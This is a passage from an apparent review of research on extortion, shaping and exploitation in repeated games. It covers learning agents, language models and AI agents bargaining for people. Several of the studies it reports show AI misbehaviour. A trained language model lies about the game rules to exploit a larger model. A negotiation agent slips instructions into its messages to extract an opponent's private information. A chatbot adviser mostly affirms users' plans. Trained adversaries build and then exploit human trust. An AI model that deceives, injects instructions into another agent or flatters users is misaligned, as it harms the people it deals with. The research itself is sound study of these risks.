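It is less clear why the shaper won. The second row of the table shows that extra information about the current episode wasn't enough. But the two players in that control learned at the same rate, while the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of its opponent's. Learning slowly may have given the shaper some of the advantage that the slowly evolving hosts had over their symbionts, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of rewarding the shaper over a whole trial. The researchers also adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, which might not be possible against an unfamiliar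 opponent.

How a shaper uses its influence depends on its payoffs. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, it led its opponent into steady cooperation. The shaper averaged 5.88 and its opponent 2.86. Two ordinary learners with the same payoffs ended up defecting.

### When both sides try to extort

Two extortioners with fixed strategies earn no surplus, but two that are still learning can do much better. Meulemans and colleagues trained shapers to extort ordinary learners, then paired the shapers with each other, and both became cooperative. An extortionate strategy rewards the other player for cooperating more, so if both players use one and can still change, each has a reason to cooperate more.

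The agents had to train against ordinary learners to reach this result. In a group of only shapers, all of them kept defecting because no agent could observe that treating a learner well makes it more cooperative. Constant defection by all was not an equilibrium in a mixed group, since an agent could gain by rewarding the learners for cooperating.

This also helps explain LOLA's behavior. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few learning steps ahead. With 20 steps of lookahead, each agent tried to extort the other, and both scored poorly. The strategy these agents had learned did extort a new ordinary learner.

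Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can reach cooperation by this route without any special method for shaping. Their agents were sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything that has happened so far. Such models can adapt to an opponent during a game without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning that language models also have.

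Each agent played games of 100 rounds. Half were against another learning agent, and half were against a memory-one strategy with randomly chosen probabilities. The agent had to judge which kind of opponent it had from the opponent's moves alone. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training algorithms.

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of this arrangement. Agents that trained only against other learning agents ended up defecting, as did agents that knew from the start whom they were facing. Both changes removed the need to work out an opponent's strategy during the game.

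The team also separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent only against random memory-one strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy within a game and move towards the best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that looks for its best reply will give in to an extortioner.
3. They paired two of the extortioners and let both continue training. Within each game, each drew the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced this until they cooperated fully.

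Adapting therefore helped the first agent against fixed strategies but made it easier to extort. The agents cooperated only when both could extort and both could still change. When only one could do both, as in the second step, it exploited the other.

### Language models that learn to take advantage

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train language models from several families against themselves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. The models often started out fairly cooperative, but all of them became greedy. This is a reason to doubt a conclusion that one might draw from the results of Weis and colleagues, that ordinary training will make AI agents cooperative if their opponents are varied enough.

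In one of the bargaining games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If both claim everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points. If they tell the truth and let the player who values the coins more take them all, they average 50.

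Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play this game against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they kept fixed and set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. Sometimes it lied about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against another OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, gave a similar result.

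This is simpler than shaping because the larger model wasn't being retrained, so the smaller one only had to find the weaknesses of a fixed opponent. But the experiment shows that a larger model can lose to a smaller one trained against it.

The researchers then tried a training method called Advantage Alignment. It rewards an agent for actions that help the other player when the agent itself has recently been doing well, and for actions that hurt the other player when it has been doing badly. These are the average scores in Trust-and-Split:

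| Pair | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained to maximize the joint score, greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, trained to maximize the joint score | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy opponents and did fairly well with each other. When Piche and colleagues fixed one of these agents and trained a new model to score as much as possible against it, the new model learned to cooperate. The fixed agent affected the new model much as an unbending player affects an extortioner. However, the fixed agent wasn't entirely fair, since it took somewhat more than half from partners who always cooperated.

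The method is also not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a model from a different family failed. Training requires information about how well the other player is doing, although the finished agent doesn't need it.

Piche and colleagues also tested whether variety alone would help, by training agents without the Advantage Alignment reward against earlier versions of themselves. The agents became greedy in every run, averaging 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier versions of the same agent are probably much less varied than Weis and colleagues' random strategies. The two experiments also differ in their models and training methods, so they don't settle how much variety language models would need.

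### How language models respond to extortion

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five open language models play the four programs that Hilbe and colleagues used with students in 2014. The models received no training for the game. Each played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, and the instructions gave the number of rounds. The table shows how much more often each player cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, in percentage points:

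| Player | Difference in cooperation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with a reminder about the total score | +80 |
| Qwen3-8B | +53 |
| Students in 2014 | +34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +33 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 |

Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Two of the three treated the two kinds of program very differently, as the students had. Llama and Gemma, which answer more directly, treated them almost the same. Llama was more likely to cooperate after its opponent had exploited it than after both had cooperated.

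Qwen's written reasoning shows why it often defected. It assumed that the program would cooperate with some probability p and calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, which is always more. That is correct for a single round, but Qwen treated p as fixed, when p depends on Qwen's move in the previous round.

The reminder was that the best move in a single round may not lead to the highest total. With it, Qwen kept cooperating with the generous programs but still soon stopped cooperating with the extortioners, so it missed points, as the students who refused had. Jung and colleagues treat a large difference as a sign of healthy reciprocity. That is reasonable if the aim is to resemble people or discourage exploitation, but refusing to cooperate couldn't change how these programs played.

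### Beyond small models and simple games

Shaping can work in games with more than two moves. Meulemans and colleagues also used a small grid world in which two agents can freeze each other for a few steps and collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Their shapers got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning and less of the freezing. As in extortion, the relationship was unequal, with the learners doing more than their share of the work, but they still earned more than learners paired with agents trained by other methods.

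The amount of practice is harder to reproduce with people. By the settings Meulemans and colleagues list, their longer-memory agents trained for about 1.2 billion rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. No person will play that many, so an agent meant to shape people would have to practise on simulated people or use a method that needs far less data. If it practised on simulated people, its success would depend on how closely they matched real ones.

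ShapeLLM also works by changing what its opponent learns in training. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that this could threaten language models that continue to train on their own interactions. A model whose weights no longer change can't be shaped this way, but it may still adapt within a conversation. Weis and colleagues' second step shows that an opponent can extort an agent that adapts only within an interaction.

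These experiments do not show how the strongest current models would fare. ShapeLLM used a single model with about 2 billion parameters, and Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be better at shaping or harder to shape. The models in the SODE experiment had between 7 and 12 billion parameters. More capable models might be better at detecting lies about rock, paper and scissors, but they might also lie more convincingly. In ShapeLLM the players could only choose C or D, so the experiment did not test promises, threats or persuasion.

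Researchers trained most of the victims in these experiments only to raise their own scores. Unlike many of the students in the 2014 experiment, these agents had no concern for fairness that might have made them refuse to give in.

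## Experiments with people facing adaptive machines

A machine can't play a billion rounds with a person, but it can practise on a model of one. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tested this idea in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), in three steps:

1. They recorded people doing a simple task and fitted a small neural network to the records. The network keeps a running summary of what a person has done and earned so far, and uses it to predict the person's next choice.
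2. They froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary earned a reward whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted.
3. They let the adversary loose on new people. In two of the three tasks, the first network followed each person's choices, and the adversary used its running summary to decide what to do next.

### Steering a choice between two squares

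In the first task, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times, and after each choice they saw whether it had earned them a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay, aiming to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply give the target more.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. The second group chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

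In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target square heavily at first. Once the simulated person had settled on that square, the adversary rewarded it less often and used up the other square's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that other square. If the person strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more.

The adversary was less effective against a learner it had not been trained on. When trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, it got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but it got the network fitted to people to do so only 58% of the time.

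In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. This adversary couldn't observe the person and controlled only the order of the symbols. People made 11.7 mistakes in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

### A trustee that builds trust and then uses it up

The machine had nothing at stake in those tasks, but the third was a real game between two players, an investor and a trustee, over ten rounds. In each round the investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to give back.

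People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, which could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. An investor breaks even if the trustee returns a third, so the investor loses money at 25% and makes money at 50%.

To get data for the network, the researchers first had 232 people play against a trustee that repaid at random. People generally invested more after a larger repayment. The researchers then trained two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and one to make the two players' totals as equal as possible.

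The selfish adversary started with high repayments to gain people's trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75% to encourage larger investments. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fair adversary.

The fair adversary also had to build trust, because equal earnings are impossible when investments are small. An investor who sends 4 units keeps 16, while the trustee receives only 12. If the investor sends 10, the trustee can return 10 of the 30 it receives, and each ends the round with 20. Against 155 people, this adversary left a smaller gap between the two players' total earnings than the other trustees did.

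Like Ann against Ben, the selfish adversary gave up points early to make cooperation look worthwhile, then exploited that cooperation. But Ann knew Ben's rule, while the adversary relied on a model fitted to only 2,320 rounds of human play.

Beating a random trustee isn't very impressive, since a random trustee returns half of what it receives on average. A simple rule, such as repaying half until the last round, might have done well too. The stakes were also tiny, at one cent per unit.

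The network learned from people who faced a random trustee, so an adversary may lead people into situations that were rare in that data, where the network could predict poorly. Dezfouli and colleagues used small networks to limit this problem, and their adversaries did only slightly worse against people than in simulation.

### Whether the machine needs a model of the person

The task with two squares comes from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They define choice engineering as the use of quantitative models to shape people's choices, whereas the more familiar choice architecture relies on general psychological principles. To compare the two, they announced a competition to design the most effective reward schedule for this task.

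They first showed in simulations that choice engineering depends on having the right model. They designed schedules for two models of human choice, Q-learning and CATIE, and tried them all on a simulated Q-learner. These are the percentages of choices that went to the target:

| Schedule | Fixed in advance | Adjusted after each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% | – |
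| Designed for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Designed for CATIE | 53% | 52% |

A schedule designed for the wrong model did worse than a simple rule of thumb.

More than 3,000 people took part in the competition. The organizers report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating earlier choices, and it clearly beat the schedules that used Q-learning or intuition. CATIE's schedule had done badly against a simulated Q-learner, so its success with people suggests that people don't learn much like Q-learners.

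An entry without a quantitative model did even better. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a program based on the idea that people like regularity. The program first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they had committed to the target again.

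People facing this program chose the target 69.8% of the time, about five percentage points more than with the best fixed schedule. Part of that advantage may come from reacting to each choice, which a fixed schedule can't do. Still, the result nearly matches the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues achieved with a fitted network, so a good intuition about how people choose may work as well as a detailed model of them.

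People lost a little by following the pattern. They collected about 25 of the 50 rewards on average, no more than random choice would have earned them, while people facing the other entries collected roughly 29 or 30. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues point out that the more strongly people favoured either option, the less they earned.

### When people exploit the machine

People can also steer machines. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), more than 600 people played a market game against one of five learning programs, mostly over the internet. They knew they were playing a computer but not how it learned.

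The game was a larger version of the earlier two-firm example, played for 40 rounds. The price was 109 minus the firms' combined output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296. If one firm leads, it produces 54 and earns 1,458, while the follower produces 27 and earns 729.

| Program | How it chose its output | How people did against it |
|---|---|---|
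| Best response | Best reply to the person's last output | Soon learned to exploit it |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to the person's whole record | Exploited it |
| Trial and error | Kept moving in one direction while its profit rose, otherwise turned back | Soon learned to exploit it |
| Reinforcement learning | Favoured outputs that had earned it more | Made their highest profits, but needed luck |
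| Imitation | Copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round | Earned less than the program on average |

(All the programs also made some random moves, so that people couldn't easily guess the rule.)

People usually exploited the best-response and trial-and-error programs by acting as the leader, and some found even more profitable ways to play. They did this without a mathematical model of their opponent, so the human is sometimes the player who plans ahead.

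The imitator resisted exploitation because copying a leader's high output lowers the leader's profit. Suppose a person produces 54 while the imitator produces 27. The person earns twice as much, so the imitator switches to 54. The price falls to 1, which only covers the cost, and both earn nothing. If the person then retreats to 27, they earn 729 and the imitator earns 1,458. The imitator doesn't copy a firm that is doing worse, so it stays at 54 and becomes the leader without any foresight.

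This protection can be expensive. Dürsch and colleagues found that people played much more aggressively against computers than other participants had played against each other in a similar experiment. Aggression was profitable against the programs that gave way, but against the imitator it left both sides with very low profits or even losses.

### What people expect from a language model

How people treat a machine depends partly on what they think it will do. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, studied this with a guessing game. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects the others to choose low numbers should choose a low number too, and if everyone follows this reasoning to the end, they all choose 0.

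The 72 students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The students who were best at strategic reasoning accounted for most of the difference. Students who chose 0 against the models often said they expected the models to reason well. Some also expected the models to be cooperative, which Barak and Costa-Gomes had not anticipated.

These expectations were wrong. Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, chose 50, so any number below 50 would have beaten them. The mistake did no harm in this game, but trusting a machine to cooperate could hurt a player if the machine maximizes only its own payoff.

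### Repeated dilemmas against GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran a laboratory experiment with 234 people in Britain. Most of them played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and knew that their partner was an AI. The rest played each other. Everyone played seven games, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game averaged about five rounds. The payoffs were 37 for defecting against a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

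Some people could chat freely with their partner before each game or before every round. Anwar and Georgalos also estimated what share of people followed each of several common strategies. In one of these, grim trigger, a player cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

| | AI, no chat | AI, chat before each game | AI, chat before every round | Person, chat before every round |
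|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Participants' cooperation | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |

Without chat, people took advantage of the AI. It cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, but cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person defected first in almost all of those. The AI then usually retaliated. Anwar and Georgalos also review earlier research on one-shot games, which found that people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

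One conversation before each game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and talking before every round added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that little was left to discuss, because the AI started by cooperating and was rarely the first to defect.

The groups without chat and with human partners played in Birmingham, while the people who chatted with the AI played in Lancaster. A difference between the two student populations is unlikely to explain a 35-point rise in cooperation. It could more easily explain why people cooperated slightly more with the AI than with each other, a gap that shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

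### Why unconditional cooperation is risky

When people could chat before every round, the most common strategy against a human partner was tit-for-tat, but against the AI it was to cooperate whatever happened. A selfish partner would find the second much more profitable. These are its expected total points over a game:

| Partner's plan | Person always cooperates | Person plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
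| Cooperate throughout | 150 | 150 |
| Defect throughout | 185 | 105 |

A person playing tit-for-tat makes defection unprofitable for their partner, but someone who always cooperates gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate and gets nothing if that partner defects in every round.

GPT-5.2 didn't use this opportunity. In the games with chat, it defected first in at most about 4% of cases, and its play mostly resembled tit-for-tat. It punished people's defections for longer than they punished its own. With chat before every round, however, it seems to have carried out only about half of its threats. Anwar and Georgalos attribute those threats to the participants, but nearly all of the 108 cases they checked must be threats by the AI, because their counts imply that people made only about 14 threats in those games.

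The AI's restraint is weak evidence of how a machine with a selfish goal would behave. Anwar and Georgalos tested one model with one set of instructions, and each game began with a fresh copy that had no memory of the person. The selfish trustee that Dezfouli and colleagues trained was a much simpler program, but it did learn to profit from people's trust.

It is also uncertain how many people would have kept cooperating with a selfish AI. Always cooperating and tit-for-tat look the same until someone defects, and only about 16% of rounds in the games with AI chat came after a defection. The difference in tit-for-tat between human and AI partners is statistically significant, but the difference in unconditional cooperation falls just short of significance.

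People's reactions to the AI's defections are more direct evidence. With chat before every round, people left 68% of its defections unpunished. Some of those defections may have been responses to the person's own, which would make forgiveness sensible. But if people forgave a selfish partner as readily, the partner would gain 7 points from each unpunished defection, and the person would lose 30.

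## When an AI acts for or advises only one side

No published experiment seems to have given AI advice to just one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. We have to infer the effects from the laboratory scores and from studies of AI advice, bargaining agents and pricing software, none of which test extortion.

### What an adviser could gain from other people's habits

People often cooperate out of habit, without calculating whether it pays, and an adviser that serves only one side could take advantage of this.

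Suppose someone follows the students' average rates from the 2014 experiment, cooperating 81% of the time after cooperation and 22% after defection, and the other player has an adviser that knows this. These would be the average scores per round:

| Client's plan | Client's score | Other person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate every round | 2.43 | 3.38 |
| Alternate between cooperating and defecting | 2.45 | 2.38 |
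| Defect every round | 1.88 | 0.78 |

Alternating is the client's best plan against this habit, but it earns only 0.02 points a round more than steady cooperation and lowers the other person's score by a full point. An adviser that counted only its client's points would still recommend it.

More forgiving people are more exposed to exploitation. Suppose someone always cooperates after cooperation and forgives 68% of defections, the rate Anwar and Georgalos found when people could chat with GPT-5.2 before every round. In that experiment's game, a client who always defected against this person could expect 159 points, compared with 150 from always cooperating. The other person's total would fall from 150 to 22.

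These calculations assume that people keep their habits while someone exploits them, which is doubtful. Opponents also gained almost nothing by exploiting the students' looser form of tit-for-tat.

More worryingly, an adviser may recommend a strategy that harms the other person even when the client gains very little from it. In the first example, a client who gave the other person's points more than a fiftieth of the weight they gave their own would do better to cooperate, but an adviser told only to maximize the client's score would miss this.

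The companies that build AI agents have not settled how much weight an agent should give the other side's interests. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, cites a Financial Times report that the AI company Anthropic is asking law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other party's interests.

### What extortion needs and what an AI can supply

Extortion requires more than taking advantage of a habit does. The game has to last long enough for the opponent to learn that giving in brings a higher payoff, and the extortioner has to stick to her strategy in the meantime. The opponent must also be unable to leave, and the extortioner mustn't lose much from a reputation for extortion.

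An AI can keep track of hundreds of small dealings and respond to each one consistently, which few people would manage. But it can't make a relationship last longer, and most long relationships offer few chances to use this ability. A tenant may stay for ten years and negotiate the rent only a handful of times. Frequent automated dealings offer more chances. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Is Really Playing?* that advertisers already leave their bidding to platforms that may choose bids in hundreds of billions of auctions a day. In such markets, however, the opponent is often software too.

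An AI could help most with commitment, because software doesn't get angry and isn't tempted by an easy 5 points. But this requires a delegate, meaning an AI that makes the moves itself, because an adviser can't commit its client to anything.

The other side also has to believe in the commitment. In the 500-round experiment where people gave in, researchers had told participants that they were playing a fixed program. A customer haggling with a company's agent has no such assurance and knows that the company could change the agent's instructions at any time. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has explored having users sign a document confirming an agent's task and the rules it must follow. Showing the other side such a document might make a fair agent easier to trust, but it might also make an unfair demand more believable.

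Whether the other person can leave depends on the market, which an AI adviser can't change directly. But it could help its client identify people who have nowhere else to go. If the other person had their own adviser, it might help them find alternatives.

Selfish behaviour may damage a client's reputation less if the client was advised to behave that way. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people could give up money to punish others who had behaved selfishly or generously. They punished selfish behaviour much more than generous behaviour. But they punished selfish people less if those people had received selfish advice than if they had received none, and it made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. They punished people more harshly for acting selfishly against generous advice than for acting selfishly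 without advice.

Disclosing that an AI is involved can also reduce what a player earns. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players bargained in groups of three, and some were labelled "AI". Even when all three joined the final agreement, players with this label earned about £0.12 a round less than those labelled human. This contrasts with the 500-round experiment, where disclosure helped the extortioner. One possible reason is that two players in a group of three can favour each other at the expense of the third, which a person with only one partner can't do.

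An AI delegate can therefore supply patience and perhaps credible commitment, but extortion also requires an opponent who can't leave, and that depends on the situation. A delegate is therefore most useful to people who already have power over others, like the double players in Kiel, who could replace anyone who refused their terms.

### Whether clients would follow the advice

People don't reliably do what an AI adviser recommends, even if they think highly of it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone.

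People rated the chatbot as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they donated £25.80 on average after talking to it, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

The chatbot mostly told people what they wanted to hear, affirming their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the donations it suggested averaged only £36.70. An adviser like this might never propose exploiting anyone, but it might well find reasons to support a client who had already decided to.

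This was a single donation with no opponent, so we can learn little from it about a long relationship in which the client can see that the advice is earning money. Advice does change behaviour in some settings. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, come closer to a strategic game. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew privately what each colour was worth to them. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model:

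- An adviser recommended each move, and the player could change it.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already planned.
- A delegate made the move, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players could also ignore the AI on any turn, and in each kind of game 28% to 38% of them never used it to make an offer. When asked which they would choose for another game, 44% of players preferred the adviser and 19% the delegate.

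Access to the adviser added less than 1 percentage point to the share of possible gains from trade that groups captured, which was about 54% without AI in an earlier study. The coach added 2.6 points and the delegate 8.4, although even the delegate's gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter. People overrode good suggestions in favour of cautious, even-looking trades such as one chip for one chip. Time pressure probably contributed, because turns lasted 60 seconds and the AI took about 10 of them to respond.

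The same filter could obstruct extortion. A client who felt too bad to defect after mutual cooperation, or who relented after a run of mutual defection, would stop enforcing the strategy. Handing the game to a delegate would remove this obstacle, but most people in the experiment didn't prefer to delegate.

The delegates also did not exploit the players who made their own offers. According to Zhu and colleagues, delegation raised the surplus of unassisted counterparts by 21.6%, because the agents proposed trades that were better for both sides. This is the most encouraging evidence on how an AI might treat people who don't have an AI of their own. But everyone in a group had access to the same help, and trading chips over nine turns gives an agent little opportunity to change how other players behave by punishing them.

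### What the laboratory scores would lead an adviser to recommend

Suppose an adviser cares only about its client's points and must choose between the strong extortionate and strong generous programs tested in the laboratory. In the 60-round game of 2014, where people didn't know they faced a computer, extortion averaged 1.92 points a round and generosity 2.37. In the 500-round game, where people were told, extortion averaged 2.94 and generosity 2.26. The adviser should therefore recommend extortion only if the game is long and the other person knows they face a fixed program, and otherwise recommend generosity.

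Often the adviser won't be sure how the other person will react. If we take these four scores at face value, extortion has the higher expected score only if the other person is at least 40% likely to behave like the students in the long disclosed game. That figure is rough because the experiments were run in two countries and used games of different lengths.

An adviser could also try extortion for 60 rounds and switch to generosity if it wasn't working. A failed trial would lose about 27 points. In a 500-round game, a successful one would gain about 340, so even a 7% chance of success would justify trying. This assumes the other person holds no grudge after a failed trial. Being ready to switch also undermines the extortion, because anyone who realizes that the extortioner will stop when she meets resistance has good reason to resist.

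The choice between these two programs is also artificial. Steady mutual cooperation earns 3 points a round, so an adviser with a good way to establish it would have little reason to recommend extortion. The exception would be if it expected the other person, like the students, to become more compliant as the game went on.

### When the other side has an adviser too

If both players have competent advisers, the outcome depends on what each can make the other believe. If one side demands χ = 3 and the other accepts, the first gets 3.73 and the second gets 1.91. If the second refuses, each gets 1. A fair deal would give each 3.

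The second adviser should therefore recommend accepting a demand that is truly fixed, but a trial refusal may be worthwhile if the demand might change. Imagine that this adviser suggests refusing for 20 rounds and then giving in if nothing has changed. The refusal costs its client about 18 points. If the first side relents by then, the client gains 1.09 points in every remaining round. The refusal is worthwhile if the chance of this is high enough:

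| Length of the game | Chance of a fair deal needed to justify refusing |
|---|---|
| 60 rounds | 42% |
| 100 rounds | 21% |
| 500 rounds | 3.5% |

So a long game makes extortion more attractive to one adviser and a trial refusal more attractive to the other. The extortioner's adviser would have to make the other side almost certain that the demand is fixed. The other side's adviser could try to commit its client to an unbending strategy first.

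A person without an adviser faces the same decision but may not realize that refusing for a while loses them little in a long relationship, or that giving in is better when the demand really is fixed. Advice would help them in either case, even though it might be to accept an unfair deal.

The two players may also get their advice from the same company. Shaki and colleagues modelled this with AI providers that each advise a share of the population and aim to raise their clients' total score. If every provider has clients on only one side of a one-round game, the possible equilibria are the same as without advice. But if a provider has clients on both sides and one exploits another, the exploited client's loss also counts in the provider's total.

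With the usual payoffs, suppose one provider advises 90% of the people on each side and a second provider advises the other 10%. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so it does best by telling them all to cooperate. The small provider tells its clients to defect, and they average 4.6 points while the large provider's clients average 2.7. The model keeps each provider's share fixed, but in reality clients would presumably notice the difference and switch to the small provider, which helps them exploit the rest.

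Repetition makes cooperation between providers possible. Shaki and colleagues proved that in a long enough game, the providers can come close to any feasible outcome, including mutual cooperation, that gives each one more than the others could hold it to. People can see that someone has exploited them without knowing whose advice that person was following, so in the proof the providers take turns making secret test moves that let the others work out who has been cheating. The proof shows that cooperation is possible, but competing companies seem unlikely to run such tests.

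All of this assumes that clients follow the advice and that everyone plays equilibrium strategies. The theorem about one-sided advice is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because the worry was about people who rely on rules of thumb instead.

### Agents that already bargain for people

According to Zhu and colleagues, the major AI providers all offer agents that can act without approval at each step. In December 2025, Anthropic tested how well such agents could buy and sell for people by running a week-long market among 69 of its employees, which it described in *Project Deal* (2026), published in April. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person then got a Claude agent with a $100 budget, which bargained with the other agents without checking back with its owner.

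The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then exchanged the actual goods. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

The stronger model got better deals:

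- Its users completed about two more deals each.
- As a seller, it got $2.68 more for the same item.
- As a buyer, it paid $2.45 less.

The average price was about $20, so these differences come to 12 or 13%. In one case, the same buyer and seller traded the same broken bicycle for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

People hardly noticed. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that it was fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them, but 11 preferred Haiku's results. (An average near 4 doesn't prove that each deal seemed fair, because deals that favoured the buyer could cancel out deals that favoured the seller.)

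Project Deal measures the effect of having a weaker agent. An AI bargained on both sides, so we can't infer from it how a person bargaining alone would have done. It was also not a test of extortion. Most of the deals were one-off sales among colleagues, and no agent had time to teach another anything.

In the laboratory, the students who refused to cooperate with extortioners could see their own and their opponent's points after every round. Someone who sees only a final price has little to compare it with, so a better-equipped opponent may be able to take more from them without provoking a refusal. In ordinary bargaining, unequal outcomes seem more likely to arise this way than through a zero-determinant strategy.

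The size of the gap in other settings is uncertain. In simulated retail haggling described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more. Agents also made mistakes that cost their users much more. One accepted a price of $900 for an iPhone when its user had wanted to spend $500. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported that Yale researchers had compared five leading models as bargainers and worked out which tends to win and why, but Yale's announcement named neither the models nor the winner.

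### Whether tough agents do better

Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively has brought little benefit so far. In Project Deal, these instructions had no statistically significant effect on how often items sold or on prices, once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, had agents trade books on behalf of employees. The model again mattered more than the instructions. According to 凤凰网, agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better, while some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their owners liked less so that everyone would get one.

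Friendliness can also help a bargaining agent. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warmer agents got better outcomes, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. But 凤凰网 reports that one agent slipped instructions into its messages to try to make its opponent reveal private information, a form of exploitation that doesn't require repeated play.

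It is unclear how much the human behind the agent matters. *Agentic Interactions* found that who designs an agent matters as much as, and often more than, the information or code that agents share. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, but its participants had only a short chat with Claude, which left little room for skill. If some people are much better than others at instructing agents, giving everyone the same model wouldn't make bargaining equal.

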